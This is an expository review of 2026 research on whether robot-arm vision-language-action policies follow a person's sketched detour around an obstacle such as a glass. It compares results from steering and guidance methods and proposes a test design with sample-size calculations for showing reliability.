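A search of work up to November 2026 found no test that changed only the route a person had drawn around an object, kept the start, end and scene fixed, and counted which side a robot arm with a learned policy passed on. No arm moved in the experiment that swapped sketches at a barrier. The trials that counted sides with hand-drawn sketches used a drone with a separate obstacle-avoidance filter. Two experiments from late 2026 come closer, though neither used a person's drawing.

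### Arrows around a post and routes past a pillar

Wu, Kumar and Berenson (2026), in *Topology-Informed Visual Prompting For Vision Language Action Policies*, had a two-armed robot lift a box out of a rack. The right arm could start between the rack's posts, where reaching straight for the box's handle would cause a collision. A vision-language model used the camera image to classify whether the arm was on the wrong side of the post. If it was, the model predicted a path around the post, and a program drew the path on the image as an arrow. The policy then moved the arms for ten steps before the process repeated.

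In 30 trials on the real robot, the arm reached the right side in 83 per cent and the robot lifted the box in 60 per cent. With a policy without arrows, the rates were 30 and 20 per cent. With PEEK, an earlier method that also draws a path but masks parts of the image, they were 20 and 3 per cent. PEEK's masks hid the rack posts, and its paths led straight to the handle.

The differences are large, but the arrows weren't the only change. The policy with arrows had also trained on simulated demonstrations of moving around the post, and Wu and colleagues don't report a version trained on those demonstrations without arrows. Some individual runs are more informative. In these, the model at first misjudged the side and drew an arrow straight to the handle, and the arm set off that way. After a later image, the model drew an arrow around the post, and the arm changed course. This is what one would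 expect if the arm were following the arrow, though it isn't a controlled comparison because the camera image had changed too.

In *Cairn*, Kratimenos, Daniilidis and Chatzipantazis (2026) compared routes more directly. They steered π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, without retraining it. A small network uses a three-dimensional scan of the scene and of the object in the gripper to propose routes for that object, each a series of positions and orientations. While π0.5 generates its next movements, a correction at each step closes about 70 per cent of the predicted gap to the next point on the route.

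The researchers tested this in 1,941 simulated scenes, about half with an obstacle, and ran each scene three times with the object already in the gripper. One baseline replaced Cairn's route with a path from 3D HAMSTER's planner and steered towards it in the same way. Another, OmniGuide, pushes the gripper away from nearby surfaces and can also pull it towards the target.

| What steered π0.5 | Success with a wall, pillar or block in the way | Obstacle scenes without contact |
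|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| Push away from surfaces | 18.0% | 63.6% |
| Push away from surfaces, pull to target | 43.2% | 70.1% |
| 3D HAMSTER's path | 8.8% | 24.6% |
| Cairn's route | 92.4% | 92.9% |

Changing the path while keeping the same policy and steering raised success from 8.8 to 92.4 per cent. This is the best evidence so far that a path can get a learned policy around an object. The table also shows that following a bad path can be harmful, since steering along 3D HAMSTER's paths caused far more contact than no steering.

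However, the paths differed in more than how they went around the obstacle. 3D HAMSTER's paths ended at the right container in only 37.7 per cent of episodes, and they don't include the object's orientation. Kratimenos and colleagues don't report whether the object passed the obstacle on the side the route specified.

A person's drawing is fixed before the arm moves, whereas Cairn normally revises its route during the run, partly to suit the motion π0.5 was already going to make. But fixing the route at the grasp barely changed success in these scenes (95.6 against 95.7 per cent). When a real arm had to carry a cube to a bowl behind a box, π0.5 succeeded in none of ten trials alone and nine of ten with Cairn. The route went over the box, which worked for this task but might not suit someone who had drawn a path to one side.

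### Why a detour is a hard case

A sketched detour has to override the route the policy would otherwise take. In the LIBERO benchmark, each task has about 50 demonstrations, all in one layout without obstacles. Kratimenos and colleagues found that the routes in these demonstrations differ by only 2 to 4 centimetres on average, so a policy that learns from them is trained on essentially one way to do each task.

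Other inputs can also lead a robot to ignore the path. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, built a policy that receives the next waypoint along with the camera images and the instruction. To test whether the waypoint mattered, they replaced its target with the robot's current position and changed nothing else. This altered the predicted movements only 0.6 per cent as much as changing the random noise did, and task success hardly changed. The images and instruction were evidently enough to finish the task. When the researchers fed the target into every layer and trained the network not to take shortcuts, erasing the target lowered success by 7.4 points.

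Steering a policy after training doesn't fully solve this, because it works mainly with routes the policy can already produce. In *DetAug*, O'Mahoney, Zoellner and Havoutis (2026) tested such methods in simulated scenes with obstacles that were absent from training. One method avoided the obstacle in 74.7 per cent of runs but completed the task in only 36.0 per cent, and it often ran out of time.

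O'Mahoney and colleagues' own method replaces the movements between grasps and releases in the training data with random arcs, leaves the grasps and releases unchanged, and gives the policy a short numerical label describing each arc. In use, a program predicts the motion for each of 32 random labels, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest collision penalty. The robot completed the task without a collision in 52.2 per cent of runs, compared with 30.6 per cent for the best alternative. Data like this would also suit a policy that follows drawn detours, with a sketch in place of the label, though they didn't test that.

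The second difficulty is that the same error can be harmless along most of the path and serious beside the glass. With the same apple and glass as before, the two centres must stay at least 8 centimetres apart. Suppose the line bows out by *b* centimetres and the arm makes only a fraction *k* of that bow. The apple clears the glass if

*kb* > 8.

To get around the object, the arm has to reproduce more than 80 per cent of a 10-centimetre bow, but only 40 per cent of a 20-centimetre one. Drawing a wider curve is therefore a sensible precaution if there is room. Someone who doesn't know *k* still can't tell how wide the curve needs to be, and *k* may be different on the side the policy rarely takes.

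A curve also doesn't show why it bends. A 3-centimetre bulge in the line might be a slip of the hand or a deliberate detour around a candle, and smoothing it out would be right only if it was a slip. The camera helps when the reason is visible, but only if the policy also treats the object with suitable care. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) found that VLAs often touched obstacles in navigation tests, and found little evidence that those better at the task adapted consistently to how much caution an object required. It would probably be safer to let people mark the reason, for instance by circling the candle as something to avoid, than to rely on the policy to infer it from a bend.

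### When the glass moves

Suppose the line passes 15 centimetres to the left of the glass, and after the person draws it, someone slides the glass 15 centimetres left, onto the line. An arm that follows the drawing exactly will now hit the glass, while one that ignores the drawing and goes straight to the plate will miss the glass by 7 centimetres.

A strict limit on departure can leave the arm no choice but to hit the glass or stop. If the glass's centre is *d* centimetres from the line and the arm may stray by up to δ, the furthest it can get from the glass as it passes is *d* + δ. It can keep to the limit and clear the glass only if

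*d* + δ ≥ 8.

With a limit of 5 centimetres, the arm can avoid a glass whose centre is 3 centimetres from the line, but not one centred on the line.

The straight route is now best if the person only wanted to protect the glass, but not if they also wanted to keep the apple away from a laptop on the right. So a reasonable default would be for the robot to stop and ask whenever an object near the line has moved since the person drew it. A program could check this by comparing the first camera image with the current one.

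RT-Trajectory has no such check. Its policy receives current camera images and the old sketch, so it has the information to avoid the glass, but it never trained on a sketch that had become wrong. It might go around the glass or straight into it, and Gu and colleagues don't report testing this. AnyUser has a separate check for obstacles ahead, which interrupts the robot's forward motion and then tests whether it can pass underneath.

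Robots that move among people face this problem constantly. *WayTrace* (2026) describes a street robot that gets a new path only every 1.5 to 3 seconds, and a pedestrian may step into the old one before then. So a faster controller, which uses new depth images five times a second, heads for a point further along the path and avoids obstacles itself. On the table, the drawing could similarly determine which side of the glass the robot passes, while a faster controller steers around the glass at its current position.

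A route chosen at the start can fail even if the objects in the scene stay still. When O'Mahoney and colleagues kept the first detour their program picked, instead of having it choose again as the arm advanced, the rate of collision-free success roughly halved. They attributed this to the partial view of the scene at the start. A person who draws on the first camera image has the same partial view.

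### How much freedom should the policy have?

There are good reasons to let the policy leave the line: people draw badly, flat pictures hide depth, and objects move. Kratimenos and colleagues also found that tighter guidance can stop the robot from finishing. Placing target points densely rather than sparsely along the route lowered success by 19.3 points, mostly because the robot was still carrying the object when time ran out.

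But someone who draws a detour for safety can't rely on a policy that may take a shortcut, even if it does well on average over many tasks, because a single failure could break something valuable.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the limit can be tighter beside the glass than elsewhere and can differ by direction. There, the arm could be free to move away from the glass but not towards it, since someone who drew a 15-centimetre bow would rarely object to one of 18 centimetres. Such a limit would keep most of the benefit of a flexible policy, but the system would have to know which object the detour is for, and a line alone doesn't show that.

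### Steering by the obstacle instead of the line

Some methods replace the drawing with a cost or reward based on the objects themselves. Vision-Language Steering (*VLS*; Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the camera image and the instruction to pick out important 3D points on the objects. A vision-language model then writes short programs, one for each stage of the task, that score any proposed motion by its distances from those points. As the policy denoises a batch of motions, the method pushes each one towards a higher score. It also copies high-scoring motions and drops low-scoring ones, weighting each motion in proportion to e*ᴿ*, where *R* is its score.

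On LIBERO-PRO, which changes the layout and tasks of LIBERO, steering raised the success rate of one version of π0.5 from 23.7 to 36.8 per cent. On a real arm, the robot succeeded in 40 per cent of trials with an unfamiliar mug, compared with none for the policy alone. Liu and colleagues report no clearances or collision rates, and the method does not rule out collisions. The weights are relative, so if every motion in the batch hits the glass, the method still returns one of them. The published algorithm takes the points from the first camera image, so if the glass moves later, the score could be based on its old position.

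Moving obstacles are the main subject of Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Streaming Stochastic Interpolant Policy*. Many policies generate a burst of movements and carry out the whole burst before responding to anything new. A *streaming* policy generates each movement as the arm carries it out, so guidance can act at every step. One version of the guidance simulates several short continuations and pushes the motion towards those with lower cost. Another uses a network trained in advance to estimate the cost. On a real arm, with 20 trials for each setting, the success rates were:

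| Method | Slow, steady obstacle | Slow, varied obstacle | Fast obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided policy that moves in bursts | 65% | 25% | 5% |
| Streaming, simple push away | 40% | 65% | 55% |
| Streaming, simulated continuations | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| Streaming, trained cost network | 90% | 75% | 65% |

Jiang and colleagues prove that their guidance, calculated exactly, makes the policy draw its motions from

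*q*(τ) ∝ *p*(τ) e^(−*J*(τ)),

where *p* is the unguided policy's distribution over motions τ, and *J* is the cost, for example for coming near an obstacle. This guarantees the right distribution, not freedom from collisions. Suppose the unguided policy hits the glass in 90 per cent of runs, and a hit costs 5 while a miss costs nothing. The guided policy would still hit it in about 6 per cent of runs. With a cost of 10, that falls to about 0.04 per cent, but no finite cost brings it to zero. In practice, the calculation is also approximate, since the simulated continuations were only three or four steps long. The researchers report that the method struggles to find long detours, and that collisions typically happen when the training data contained no suitable way around.

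Avoiding an object at the last moment can itself cause damage. *LAGO Policy* (2026) describes a robot pouring from a teapot while a safety filter moved each unsafe action to the nearest safe position. The arm jerked upwards to avoid an obstacle, the gripper opened, and the teapot tipped over. Planning a smooth path all the way to the goal worked better.

A sketch and an obstacle cost could work together. If *D*(τ, *s*) is the distance between the motion and the sketch *s*, *C*(τ) is the cost of coming near the glass where it stands now, and the weights *w* and *v* set how much each matters, the total cost could be

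*J*(τ) = *w D*(τ, *s*) + *v C*(τ).

The first term would favour the drawn side, and the second would keep the arm clear of the glass, even after somebody moved it. Neither VLS nor the streaming method was tested with a person's drawing in this way. To guarantee that the arm avoids the glass, the system would also need to stop the arm when no safe motion is available and to locate the glass reliably, which is hard because depth cameras often fail to detect clear glass.

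### A test that would answer the question

The test could use the same table, with the apple, plate and glass in fixed positions. People draw two lines with the same start, end and circles, one passing the glass on the left and the other on the right. The robot gets each person's first attempt, not the best of several. The runs fall into four groups:

| Glass | Sketch | What the runs would show |
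|---|---|---|
| Absent | Left and right | Whether the line alone sets the route |
| In place | Left and right | Whether the arm takes the drawn side and clears the glass |
| Moved onto the line after drawing | Left and right | Whether the arm goes around, stops or hits the glass |
| In place | Circles without a line | Which route the policy takes by itself |

For each run, the researchers would report which side of the glass the arm passed on, the smallest gap between the glass and any part of the arm or its load, and whether the apple reached the plate. They should also report how often all three were satisfactory in the same run, because if each is satisfactory in 95 per cent of runs, all three together could be satisfactory in as few as 85 per cent. Before the runs with a moved glass, they would need to tell people what the detour is for and decide what counts as correct.

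Parts of this design already exist. *Action QFormer* (2026) scores a moving robot's predicted paths separately for taking the instructed side and for entering forbidden areas. *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains a policy on two demonstrations, one passing to the left of an obstacle and one to the right. It doesn't count contact alone as a failure, but this test would have to.

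Scoring which side of an object the robot passed needs some care. *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?* (2026) describes a task in which a model must infer from a demonstration which side of each stick a robot's tip passed. According to the task's instructions, the two endpoints don't determine the side, and the robot's right is the left of the image when the camera faces the robot. Describing routes as clockwise or anticlockwise from above avoids this left-right confusion.

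A second problem is the obstacle's shape. Wu and colleagues classify the arm's position relative to the rack with a *linking number*, a whole number that counts how many times one closed loop winds through another. Bending the loops changes this number only if one passes through the other. That suits a rack, whose posts form part of a loop, but a glass on a table has no loop. One could lift a path on the glass's left over the rim and lower it on the right without touching anything. The test should therefore score the side as if the glass were an endlessly tall post, and count passes over the top separately.

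### How many runs would show that it is reliable?

A few runs can show that the drawing makes a difference. If the policy ignores the line, it has at most a one-in-four chance of taking the correct side in both runs of a left-and-right pair. It would get all of five pairs right by luck less than once in 1,000 times.

Showing that the robot goes around the glass *reliably* takes far more. If the true failure rate is *p* and runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. For 20 clean runs, it is about 14 per cent, or one broken glass in seven attempts. To show that the rate is below a given level, the researchers would need at least this many runs:

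| Failures in the test | To show a rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 runs | 59 runs | 299 runs |
| One | 46 runs | 93 runs | 473 runs |

By the same standard, Cairn's nine successes in ten trials with the box are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent.

To be likely to pass, the robot also has to fail much less often than the 1 per cent standard allows. A robot that fails once in 200 runs meets the standard, but it would get through 299 runs without a failure only about 22 per cent of the time, compared with about 74 per cent for one that fails once in 1,000.

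These numbers apply to each group of runs separately, because success with the glass in place doesn't show what happens after somebody moves it. At two minutes a run, 299 runs take about ten hours. The layouts and the people drawing should also vary, because repeating one drawing on one table 299 times would show only that the robot can handle that drawing on that table. This is easier in simulation, where Kratimenos and colleagues ran 5,823 episodes for their main comparison, but a simulated glass leaves out some of what makes a real one hard to avoid.
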